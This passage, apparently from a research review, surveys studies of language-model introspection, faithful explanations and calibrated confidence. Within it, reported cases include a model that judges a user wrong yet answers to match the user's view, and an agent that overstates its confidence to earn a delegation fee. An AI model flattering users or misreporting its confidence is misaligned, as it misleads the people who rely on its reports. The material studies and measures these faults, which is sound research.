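In every family, the models' own explanations helped predictors more than other models' explanations did, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. The advantage is small, however. Other models' explanations gave about nine tenths of the benefit, so most of what the predictors learned was about the task or how language models approach it. For a predictor that starts at 70% accuracy, an advantage of 3 points in NSG raises accuracy by 0.9 points.

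Resemblance could explain the rest of the advantage without any self-examination, since a model that generally gives weight to chest pain will also tend to cite it. The comparison left out models of the same family, whose explanations might have worked as well as the model's own. Some models could also draw on their written reasoning, although Gemma 3, which has none, still showed an advantage. The researchers also varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer. An explanation that comes first can help produce the answer, and it can then be accurate without the model looking back on its decision.

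Reasoning that a model writes before answering can help predict its other answers much more than an explanation written afterwards. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three small models answer questions about a passage, then tested whether a predictor could anticipate their answers to another question about the same passage. Explanations written after the answer raised the predictor's accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points, while step-by-step reasoning before the answer raised it by 18 to 24.

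Much of this larger gain came from information about the passage. Reasoning by Llama-3-8B improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2. The difference of about 6 points might be specific to Llama. In both examples that Hong and Roth print, the reasoning covers the subject of the follow-up question, which must have made the answers easier to predict.

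### Training explanations to pass the test

If a test can score explanations, developers can train models on the score. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded a model for reasoning that let a second model predict the first model's answer to a changed question. In one setting, they removed a hint from the question. In the other, a language model wrote the changed question, for instance by asking about a different kind of mixture or replacing "most" with "least".

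To score the hint setting, they combined the share of real influences that the second model detected with the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly cleared:

G-mean = √(true positive rate × true negative rate)

Because of the second term, a model can't score well by attributing every answer to the hint. Training raised the G-mean by about 35 points. On one dataset of logic problems, the second model identified 12% of real influences before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms in under 3% of the other cases.

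On the more general questions, accuracy rose by only about 2 points. In two of the four datasets in the main comparison, this gain also appeared when the second model could not read the reasoning, so it came from the models' answers becoming more predictable. Training in one setting did not help in the other. Training on hints *against* an answer, such as a comment marking it as incorrect, raised the G-mean only from 53% to 57%.

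When a model's reasoning failed the test, the model rewrote it to say explicitly that the hint had influenced the answer, and then trained on the new version. One trained model was asked whether a woman was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut, and the user said that she wasn't. The model reasoned that she was wrong, wrote that it would adjust its response to the user's view, and answered that she wasn't. Disclosing the influence is much more useful to a reader than leaving it out, but a model trained this way is likely to learn to report one familiar kind of influence without learning to find the causes of its behaviour in general.

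### Causes that nobody planted

To study more varied causes, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues built an automated system called CHIVE (*Would This Change Your Answer?*, 2026). It collects 30 responses from a model to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags surprising behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. The investigator then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the system collects new responses, and another model counts how many show the behaviour. Finally, a judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

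In one investigation, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to, but not including, the first input and adds the second, so inputs of 10 and 2 give results from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, typically saying 2 to 9. Adding a comment that spelled out what the inputs did barely helped, and Gemma still got the range wrong 73% of the time. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses, so the names "max" and "min" had evidently misled Gemma.

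CHIVE also finds unfaithful reasoning in prompts with no planted hint. Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's being a big hit. When the investigator moved the show to the end of the list, Qwen picked it in only four responses. The shoppers who kept choosing the right-most stockings were similarly mistaken about their reasons.

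Karvonen and colleagues base their tests on the measured results of the edits rather than on the investigator's explanations, because many of those explanations probably miss part of the cause. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and dropped the cases in between. The false claims are hard to dismiss because the investigator had thought each of those edits worth trying.

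### What hidden states add

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a predictor does better when it can use a tool that reads the model's hidden states. They tried three tools. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. A natural-language autoencoder turns a hidden state into a written description. A sparse autoencoder breaks a hidden state down into a few active components, each with a short label. The predictor could use one of the tools up to five times before judging a claim about Gemma 3 27B. The table gives the AUROC of its judgments.

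| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. More tool calls did not help, and neither did an overnight search by Claude Fable 5 for better prompts and settings. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning.

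The tools usually detected both the edited feature and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only three of the 479 true claims. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the transcript already showed.

Some descriptions were misleading. In one task, Gemma had to call a tool for a streaming site and filled in the channel name "xqc", which it had copied from the settings of an unrelated tool. The descriptions suggested that it was thinking of famous streamers, and xQc is one. The predictor therefore wrongly concluded that changing the settings would make no difference.

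The same kinds of tool have helped researchers uncover quirks that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Such a quirk often shows up as a concept that isn't in the prompt. But the cause of ordinary behaviour is already in the prompt, and the hard part is knowing which part of it mattered. That information might be in the hidden states in a form that these tools miss, or it might be in the network's weights. If it is in the weights, even a model that could read its own hidden states perfectly would struggle to explain its behaviour.

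The test excluded tools that change hidden states, because using them comes close to running the experiment that the predictor is supposed to predict.

### Training to predict and training to explain

Karvonen and colleagues used the investigations as training data in two ways, with separate copies of Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. They trained some copies to answer yes or no to whether a proposed edit to one of their own conversations would change their behaviour. They trained others to write a structured report listing the causes of the behaviour and the experiments that supported them.

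Training on predictions worked well. On new investigations, including simulated safety tests of a kind not in the training data, both models came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcript. The smaller model may partly have learned its judgment from Opus, which had run its investigations, but the larger model had investigated itself and so had no stronger model to learn from.

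The researchers then tested models from both kinds of training on hints, which neither kind had covered. The hint had changed the model's answer in half the cases and made no difference in the rest. The table shows how often each trained model said the hint mattered.

| Model | Type of hint | Predictions: hint mattered | Predictions: hint did not matter | Explanations: hint mattered | Explanations: hint did not matter |
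|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion | 82% | 9% | 84% | 82% |
| Qwen3-8B | Cue in an exam question | 83% | 53% | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion | 11% | 0% | 61% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Cue in an exam question | 45% | 1% | 70% | 29% |

After training on explanations, the smaller model cited the hint as a reason about equally often whether or not it had mattered, so readers couldn't use its explanations to tell whether the hint had an effect. The larger model's explanations were much better, with 68% correct about the hint, compared with 59% before training. The yes-or-no predictions were correct in about 64% of cases and were "no" too often. Only the smaller model was clearly worse at explaining the hint's effect than at predicting it.

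The new investigations were a harder test of the explanations. Five models, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, judged claims about edits with and without the explanations. Untrained models' explanations did not help any of these readers. Trained models' explanations helped the weak readers but made the strong ones, who already understood much of the behaviour from the transcript, less accurate. This was because the explanations confidently described specific effects and were often wrong.

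This suggests that a model can learn to predict its behaviour without learning to explain it usefully to others. But other differences between the two kinds of training could produce the same result. The yes-or-no question gives the model a possible cause to judge, whereas to write an explanation the model has to find one in a long prompt. The models learned to predict from measured labels, but they learned to explain by imitating an investigator's interpretations. Those interpretations also quoted results of experiments that the investigator had run and the model had not, so training may have taught the models to invent such results.

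The scoring may also have been unfair to the explanations, because a good explanation can fail to address the particular edit that a reader has to judge. When the researchers looked only at behaviour with a single clear trigger, the trained models named that trigger more often than the untrained ones did. The researchers regard this result as preliminary because the same system produced both the training data and the test.

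Both tasks are also self-reports. A model that answers "yes, renaming the inputs would change my answer" is informing somebody, and the models had no chance to use their predictions to correct themselves. So the contrast is between judging a cause that someone else suggests and coming up with one. If this contrast holds up, a person who doubts a model's answer may learn more from asking "would you have said this without my opinion?" than "why did you say this?"

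### Why the findings on self-knowledge differ

Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict each other, using the cross-training method of Binder and colleagues. Each model learned from 23,944 examples of its own behaviour or of the other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. This result appears to contradict that of Mayne and colleagues, but the two studies differ in several ways.

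| | Mayne and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Explain an answer about a short record | Predict the effect of an edit to a conversation |
| Outsider | A model from another family that gave the same answer | A model trained on the same records of behaviour |
| Advantage for the model itself | 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG | None found |

The outsiders in the first study saw only one answer from the model they were explaining, so the model had an advantage if it had any habits of its own. In the second study, the outsider had thousands of records from which it could learn such habits. Both results would follow if models know their own tendencies somewhat better than strangers do, but no better than a well-informed observer. A stricter version of the first study would show the outsider many of the model's earlier answers before asking it for an explanation.

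Some evidence does not fit this account. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Li and colleagues trained the same two models on hints and found an advantage for the model itself, whereas Binder and colleagues had found none when they used hints with a different pair of models. The effect may be fragile. Alternatively, a model may have to learn its general habits before training can bring out any private self-knowledge, and this takes longer when the behaviour is varied.

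The studies also set different standards for a useful explanation. Mayne and colleagues' predictors were mid-sized models that saw a short record and an answer, so they could learn a lot from being told which features mattered, whereas CHIVE's readers saw the whole conversation. CHIVE also looks for behaviour that surprises the investigator, while the medical and employment records were ordinary cases. A model can explain an ordinary decision fairly well by giving the reasons anyone would expect, but those reasons are of little use when the model has done something strange.

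## What listeners learn from a system's statements

The readers in those two studies were language models, but most self-reports are meant for people. A report succeeds only if it helps its reader judge more accurately whether the system is right, or make a better decision. A model with a good confidence signal can still fail at this, because the reader usually sees only its words.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the information in a model's confidence reaches people who read its answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers measured confidence on the exam questions as the probability a model gave to its chosen option. On the trivia questions they used P(True), the probability the model gave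 to its answer being true. They recruited 301 people online and showed each of them 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, but not its confidence. The participants estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

Of these participants, 122 read explanations as the models normally write them.

| Model | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
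| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and on the exam questions they also trusted the models too much. The choice of questions may explain some of this excess trust. The researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure of, and the models got only 50% to 63% right, which is probably less than people expect of a chatbot. But the choice of questions can't explain why people were so poor at picking out the wrong answers.

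The other 179 participants read explanations altered to express one of three confidence levels (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and to be long, short or without any reasoning. For GPT-3.5, the typical lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. People's estimates rose with the stated confidence, as they should, but also with length, although the extra words did not help people separate right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for those with no reasoning.

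Steyvers and colleagues had assigned the phrases without regard to the model's confidence, so only some of them matched it. When they kept only the matching cases, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with low model confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This analysis simulates matched wording, since nobody read a whole series of matched answers. The result shows that people can use an honest report, but it doesn't show that a model would give one, because the experimenters chose the phrases.

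Participants also answered the exam questions themselves after reading the model's answer. Matched wording improved their estimates but did not make them right more often. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. The participants mostly lacked the knowledge to answer such questions, and a warning that an answer may be wrong doesn't tell them which answer is right. The same warning would be more useful to someone who could look the answer up or ask an expert.

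### Matching the words to the model's doubt

An answer has faithful calibration when its wording conveys as much uncertainty as the model has, whether or not the answer is true. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured the two sides separately. To estimate a model's intrinsic confidence in a claim, they had it answer the same question 20 more times and calculated how far the new answers supported the claim. A second model then scored how decisive the original wording sounded, from 0 to 1. These scores correlated at 0.67 with people's ratings of common hedges. For a response with N claims,

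faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a model says without hedging that a politician was born in 1961, so the statement's decisiveness is 1, but only 12 of the 20 new answers agree. The statement's faithfulness is then 1 − |1 − 0.6|, or 0.6. "Possibly born in 1961" would probably score higher.

The overall score gives every level of confidence equal weight when averaging faithfulness, so a model that sounds certain about everything gets 0.5. Without instructions about uncertainty, the 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 across ten datasets and often expressed no doubt. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the averages only to between 0.50 and 0.62, even with the best wording for each dataset.

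Metacognitive prompts, which describe the model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and give it examples of hedges, did better. On a set of factual questions, they raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75. But a model that hedged every claim to exactly 0.5 would also score 0.75, and readers would learn nothing from its hedges, so a higher score alone doesn't show that the model's words follow its doubt. Liu and colleagues checked four models and found that prompts with the examples of hedges but no mention of metacognition produced between half and about four fifths of the improvement. Human judges preferred responses from metacognitive prompts to those from a simple request for uncertainty in 83% of comparisons, though the judges were not tested on whether the responses helped them spot errors.

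Training has achieved more. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) had small models attach a confidence score to each sentence and rewarded scores that matched the models' intrinsic confidence. The models also had to predict how faithful their scores were, and accurate predictions increased the reward for responses that were more faithful than average.

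| Model | Before training | Ordinary reward | Reward with self-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

These scores use a refined version of the same measure. With metacognitive prompts, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70. The trained models were about equally faithful at every level of confidence, which constant hedging could not achieve. They produced only the numbers, but almost all of the improvement remained when another model turned those numbers into phrases.

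### How "probably" can be faithful and still mislead

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with the word "probably", and for each one, 14 of 20 new answers to the same question agree with it, so the model's intrinsic confidence is 70%. If the reader takes "probably" to mean 70%, the wording is perfectly faithful. But the model consistently repeats some popular misconceptions, and only 45 of the answers are right. A reader who acts on all 100, gaining a point for each right answer and losing one for each wrong answer, expects to gain 40 points but loses 10.

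The trained Llama model comes close to this example. It answered 41% of questions correctly, and its intrinsic confidence had a Brier score of 0.26. A reader who knew that confidence exactly and treated it as the chance of being right would have done slightly worse than by assuming 50% for every answer, which gives a score of 0.25. Qwen scored better, at 0.19. Wording that faithfully conveys a model's confidence also conveys any errors in that confidence.

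Readers may also disagree about what "probably" means. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) therefore treats the meaning of a hedge as a spread of probabilities instead of a single number, and rewrites answers accordingly. Its results still depend on how good the underlying confidence signal is.

A model could use "probably" in its own way without misleading readers, as long as it used the word consistently enough for them to learn what it meant. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) calculated the average intrinsic confidence behind each hedge for 13 models on 11 datasets. When they used these averages to estimate a model's confidence on new questions, the typical error was 0.08 to 0.16 within the same dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 on other datasets.

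The order of the hedges, from least to most confident, looked more stable, in large part because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the hedges. When that category was excluded, the rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A reader can therefore learn that a plain statement is more confident than a hedged one, but not necessarily that "probably" is more confident than "I think".

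Numbers are less vague than words, but they can also be hard to correct. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models are most overconfident on hard tasks but underconfident on the easiest ones. Subtracting 15 points from every stated confidence would therefore make the figures for the easiest tasks less accurate. Similarly, the listener in the earlier example who read "99%" as 70% was using a correction that no longer fit when the questions became harder.

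### Human and model readers of explanations

Mayne and colleagues found that explanations help other models predict a model's answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether explanations also help people. Twenty-eight student volunteers saw GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. They guessed how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it.

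The volunteers' accuracy rose slightly, from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose considerably, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. With 700 guesses in each round, a two-point gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The explanations always came in the second round, so practice may account for some of the added confidence.

Some explanations misled volunteers. One explanation from GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question.

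Model readers seemed to gain far more than the volunteers did. Explanations raised average accuracy by about 30 points for GPT-3.5 and about 15 for GPT-4.1. But the models could decline to guess, which counted as an error, whereas the volunteers had to choose. The table shows GPT-4.1's results for one kind of follow-up question, when it read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning.

| GPT-4.1 as reader | Without explanation | With explanation |
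|---|---|---|
| Share of questions on which it guessed | 59.1% | 79.9% |
| Accuracy when it guessed | 82.6% | 86.8% |
| Accuracy over all questions | 48.8% | 69.3% |

If GPT-4.1 had guessed more often but no more accurately, its overall accuracy would still have risen to 66%, so about 17 of the 20 points came from its greater willingness to guess. If it had instead tossed a coin whenever it declined to guess, step-by-step reasoning would have raised its accuracy by about 7 points, averaged over all seven kinds of follow-up question. That is still more than the volunteers' gain of two points, but the gap is much smaller than the original figures suggest.

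The explanations made both GPT-4.1 and the volunteers more confident. GPT-4.1's added confidence was mostly justified, because its guesses stayed accurate as it made more of them, but the volunteers' had little to support it. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that people who received a model's advice trusted its information more afterwards. The more closely they followed the advice, the more their confidence in both the model and themselves grew.

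### When the listener is another agent

A computer program can correct a biased report every time if someone has worked out the correction. *LoMASA* (2026), a sales assistant that prepares quotes for businesses, can pass a case from a fast model to a slow one and then to a human. Its designers calibrate the probabilities the model assigns to its options, then set thresholds to achieve a target error rate. The code applies the correction, so no model has to estimate another's reliability.

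Agents' stated confidence can become less useful as they debate. In the debates analysed in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), confidence rose by 5.5 points when the final answer was right and by 10.5 when it was wrong. Even wrong answers ended with confidence near 90%, so an agent that gave more weight to a confident colleague late in such a debate would learn little about which answer was right. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) aims to fix this by training agents to state calibrated confidence from 0 to 10 and to use each other's scores to reach correct answers.

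Untrained models can give too much weight to what they are told. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) compared a model's response to another model's advice with that of an ideal Bayesian observer, which weights each piece of evidence correctly. The model gave too much weight to advice that contradicted its answer but not to advice that agreed with it, so discounting all advice equally would not correct the error.

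The tone of a message can also affect whether a model answers a problem itself or delegates it. *Nudgeability* (2026) exposed reasoning models to confident or doubtful language and gave them that choice. The language changed how often they delegated, by more than 60 percentage points in the largest cases. But whether they changed their decision on a problem was only weakly related to whether they could solve it unaided.

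A system may also have a reason to mislead. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), a language-model agent knew its true chance of success and earned a fee if a user delegated the task to it. Where the theory predicted it would always report high confidence, it did so about 72% of the time when its chances were low. The agent already knew its chances, so better introspection would not have made its reports more honest, and a listener has to take the fee into account.

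None of these experiments gives people and models the same biased speaker and the same record of its errors, so they do not show whether people or models correct better for a known bias. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) is the closest to such a test with models, though its models judged partners by explicit rules and past results rather than by stated confidence. In each of 324 scenarios, a model made three decisions about whether to rely on an imperfect partner, check its work or help it. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice all three times in 97% of scenarios, and the other six models did so in 57% to 82%.

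Most of the models checked too often. In 32 scenarios where a check cost more than it was worth, Claude Sonnet 5 paid for one in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one of these scenarios, a check cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, but every model except GPT-5.6 Sol bought it. In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities that followed from the evidence. This corrected some mistakes but caused new ones, so even a listener with accurate information about its partner's reliability may not use it correctly.

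## Training systems to report on themselves

Listeners can correct for some faults in a self-report, and developers can try to remove them by training. But training needs right answers, and nobody has them for some of the states that people most want to ask about. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, proposed a way round this. They wanted evidence on whether AI systems could have conscious experiences, pain or desires, and thought that language models' own statements provided almost none, since a model may produce "I am in pain" only because people write such sentences. They suggested training a model on many questions about itself that researchers can check, such as how likely it is to answer a question correctly, while avoiding rewards that favour particular answers about its inner life. They hoped the model would learn to base its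 answers on its own states and report them truthfully, even on questions that nobody could check.

For this to work, the model's access to its own states and its honesty about them must both carry over, and a model could gain either without the other. Since nobody can test the final step directly, Perez and Long suggest holding back whole categories of checkable questions during training and seeing whether the model answers those well too. They admit that some checkable questions require no introspection and that the training might alter the states being studied. The idea matters beyond consciousness because the real reasons for a decision are often hard to check too.

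### Dispositions learned from examples

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as taking risks. According to *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), the models could then report the tendency with significant accuracy, although nothing in the conversation revealed it. The models may have had some access to what they had learned. But the same training may also have separately taught them to call themselves risk-seeking.

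Plunkett and colleagues asked for something harder to pick up by association. They invented 100 characters, each facing one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing between two condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each character had a random weight w between −100 and +100 for each attribute, and chose the option with the higher total

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅a₅

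where each a is the option's value on one attribute, put on a common scale. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character without ever showing them the weights.

They then used 50 new choices per character to estimate the weights each model was using, and asked the model in separate conversations how heavily it weighed each attribute. The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Common sense can't explain these correlations, because a character was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. When the original models were asked the same questions, their answers correlated with the estimates at only 0.10 and −0.01.

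Next, the researchers trained the models to report the weights of half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. In a third experiment, the training also improved reports about choices that the models made based on their existing preferences, not ones learned through fine-tuning. This is a small example of the transfer that Perez and Long hoped for, though from one set of attribute weights to another.

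In this training, the researchers treated the weights they had tried to instil as the right answers. These correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the weights the models actually used, so a model that perfectly reported the intended weights would have scored higher than either trained model did. The results therefore don't show whether the reports depended on the process that makes the choices or on a separate record of what the examples had in common. Morris and Plunkett (2025) call the second possibility "causal bypassing", where a report is accurate but doesn't depend on the state it describes.

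### Accurate reports that arrive late

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for the difference inside the network. They repeated the experiment with open Qwen3 models, training only small sets of added weights called adapters. They never trained the models to report anything. The 32-billion-parameter model learned to make the choices before it learned to describe them.

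| Checkpoint in training | Correlation of choices with the intended weights | Correlation of reports with choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well, but their reports did not become accurate in the same way. The reports from the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models even ended up negatively correlated with their choices, and the researchers can't fully explain why.

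Removing the adapter's layers one after another showed that the later checkpoint stored the preferences five or six layers earlier in the network. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that a model can describe a preference only if the preference is available early enough for its existing language machinery to use. They tested this on the 40-layer Qwen3-14B, which reported its preferences poorly when they trained all its layers. Its reports were markedly more accurate when they forced it to store the preferences early by training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. Where a model stores knowledge therefore affects whether it can report it, even when its choices are equally good either way.

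They then looked for a way to detect accurate reporting without reading the reports. For each of 32 new characters, they trained one small adapter on top of the early checkpoint and another on top of the late one. They estimated how much each part of the adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share.

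This is evidence against causal bypassing, since the reports and the choices partly depend on the same weights. Such a test would be most valuable for reports that nobody can check. But the scores of the two groups overlap, so the method can't yet classify an individual model. All 32 pairs also use the same two checkpoints, and the difference in similarity may partly reflect something else that changed between them.

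### Explaining internal computations

Unlike preferences, much of what happens inside a network does not show in its choices. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used standard interpretability experiments to generate the right answers to three kinds of question: what sort of text activates a given direction in the hidden states, how replacing part of the hidden state with the state from another sentence would change the output, and how removing the hint "Hint: A" from an exam question would change the answer.

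They trained different models to answer these questions about the same target. For the second and third kinds, the target was Qwen3-8B, and the table shows how often an answer was right about both whether the output would change and what it would become.

| Model giving the explanation | Replacing a hidden state | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54% | 58% |
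| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5% | 9% |

Training made Qwen's self-reports much more accurate. Without it, Qwen predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing a hint would change its answer, but removing the hint changed the answer in about half. A model also explained its own behavior better than a different model explained it.

On the first kind of question, much of this advantage seems to come from the explainer's resemblance to the target. When the target was Llama-3.1-8B, its own descriptions scored 76 out of 100, and those of its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, scored 77. Descriptions from the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 64, but this rose to 74 when the researchers first trained a conversion between the two models' hidden states. Scores apparently depended on whether the explainer's hidden states had the same format as the target's. For this task the researchers placed the vector in the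 explainer's input, so the explainer had to interpret the vector but did not have to find it within itself.

The method has practical value because interpretability experiments are expensive to run. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama's explanations of its own features reached 71% to 89% of their final scores, depending on the measure. Qwen, trained to explain Llama's features, reached 24% to 66% of its final scores, which were lower than Llama's.

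Strictly speaking, none of these models explained itself. Each explained a frozen copy of itself while training continued to change it, so by the end it might have been describing an earlier version of itself.

### Keeping up with a changing model

When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour, the training changed that behaviour and made the records out of date. One could regenerate the records after every training step, but that takes a lot of compute. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that regenerating them is sometimes unnecessary.

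They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer to a question would change if they removed a cue, such as a hint. The right answers came from the original model and stayed fixed. The training minimised

loss = error in explanations + λ × change in behaviour

where λ sets how strongly the training discourages the model from drifting away from its original behaviour. It still drifted somewhat. Suppose the original model answered A with a hint and B without it, so that the training data called for "my answer would change to B". If the trained model now answers B in both cases, the training data have taught it something false about itself.

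In such conflicts, the trained model usually described its current behaviour correctly. It did so in 79% of cases on exam questions with hints and in 82% on moral judgements of Reddit stories, where the cue was first-person or third-person framing. On refusals, where the cue was the user's claimed role, it did so in 63%. When λ was zero, the model drifted further, and its explanations matched the original model's behaviour better than its own.

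A model can learn the truth from out-of-date answers, probably because it learns a procedure from them. To say what it would answer without the hint, it can work out an answer while ignoring the hint, using its current weights. Guo and colleagues found support for this by copying hidden states between prompts. The copies that changed the model's answer also tended to change its explanation, with a correlation of 0.89 across positions in the network, compared with 0.53 in the model they had trained with λ at zero. This procedure resembles the self-simulation that may explain the results of Binder and colleagues.

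Guo and colleagues tested how wrong the training data can be. In one experiment, they rewrote the explanations at every step so that a chosen share agreed with the model's current behaviour. The model's reports followed its current behaviour when at least 70% of the explanations agreed with it, but not when 60% or less did. In another experiment, they trained Qwen entirely on explanations of Llama's behaviour, which matched the original Qwen's in only 53% of cases. Qwen still described itself better than it described either original model, though its accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%. This result is hard to reconcile with a simple 70% threshold. Perhaps consistent errors in the explanations do less damage than random ones, but Guo and colleagues say their account is incomplete, and one of their tests with different learning rates is evidence against it.

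The model's reports also stayed accurate for behaviour that came from other training. The researchers trained the model to explain its answers to ordinary exam questions, while also teaching it to answer nonsense questions about invented things without explanations. It then explained its answers to the nonsense questions correctly 90.5% of the time. A model without the nonsense training could predict these answers only at chance. In further experiments, the researchers added ordinary training material, including warm, sympathetic replies of a kind known to make models more sycophantic, and the explanations changed along with the behaviour. Developers could use such explanations to notice unintended effects of training.

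However, each model learned about only one kind of cue, and the method needs behaviour that varies with the cue. If a model refuses almost every harmful request regardless of the user's role, the correct answer is almost always "my response would not change", and the model can learn to repeat that without using any knowledge of itself.

### Naming the experts that ran

Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, distinguishes introspection from a simpler ability, proprioception. In people, this is the sense of where one's limbs are, which others can check by looking. Geiping wanted similar questions for language models, ones that have true answers whether or not the model reports them. By this distinction, Perez and Long proposed training models mostly on questions about proprioception, but the questions they ultimately wanted answered are about introspection.

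The main example uses a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many blocks, called experts, and a component called a router picks a few of them for every token. The model has to answer questions such as which expert layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". The answer cannot be inferred from the text, but anyone who can inspect the network can look it up. Other questions are about the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens, or the predictions it would have made at an earlier layer.

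Geiping insists that the right answers come from the current model, because all these quantities depend on the weights, which every training step can change. An outdated answer describes a state that no longer occurs, so the model can reduce its error only by guessing from clues in the text, which is the opposite of what the training is for. The training program therefore reads each right answer from the same run of the network that it uses to correct the model. It also gives little weight to questions that a simple table of the usual expert for each word can answer.

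Guo and colleagues succeeded with fixed answers on a different kind of task, so this only seems to conflict with their result. A model can answer a question about a hint using a procedure that stays valid when the weights change. But an expert's number is arbitrary, so learning an earlier number doesn't help the model report the current one.

The main model, LFM2.5-8B-A1B, has 32 experts in each routing layer, so a random guess at the top expert would be right 3% of the time. The table of usual experts was right 19% of the time. After training on this question alone, the model named the top expert correctly in 70.5% of its answers in conversation, and in 62.5% of the cases that the table got wrong. Some questions were much harder. When asked what share of the weight the top expert received, the model was right only about 8% of the time, barely better than the table's 6%.

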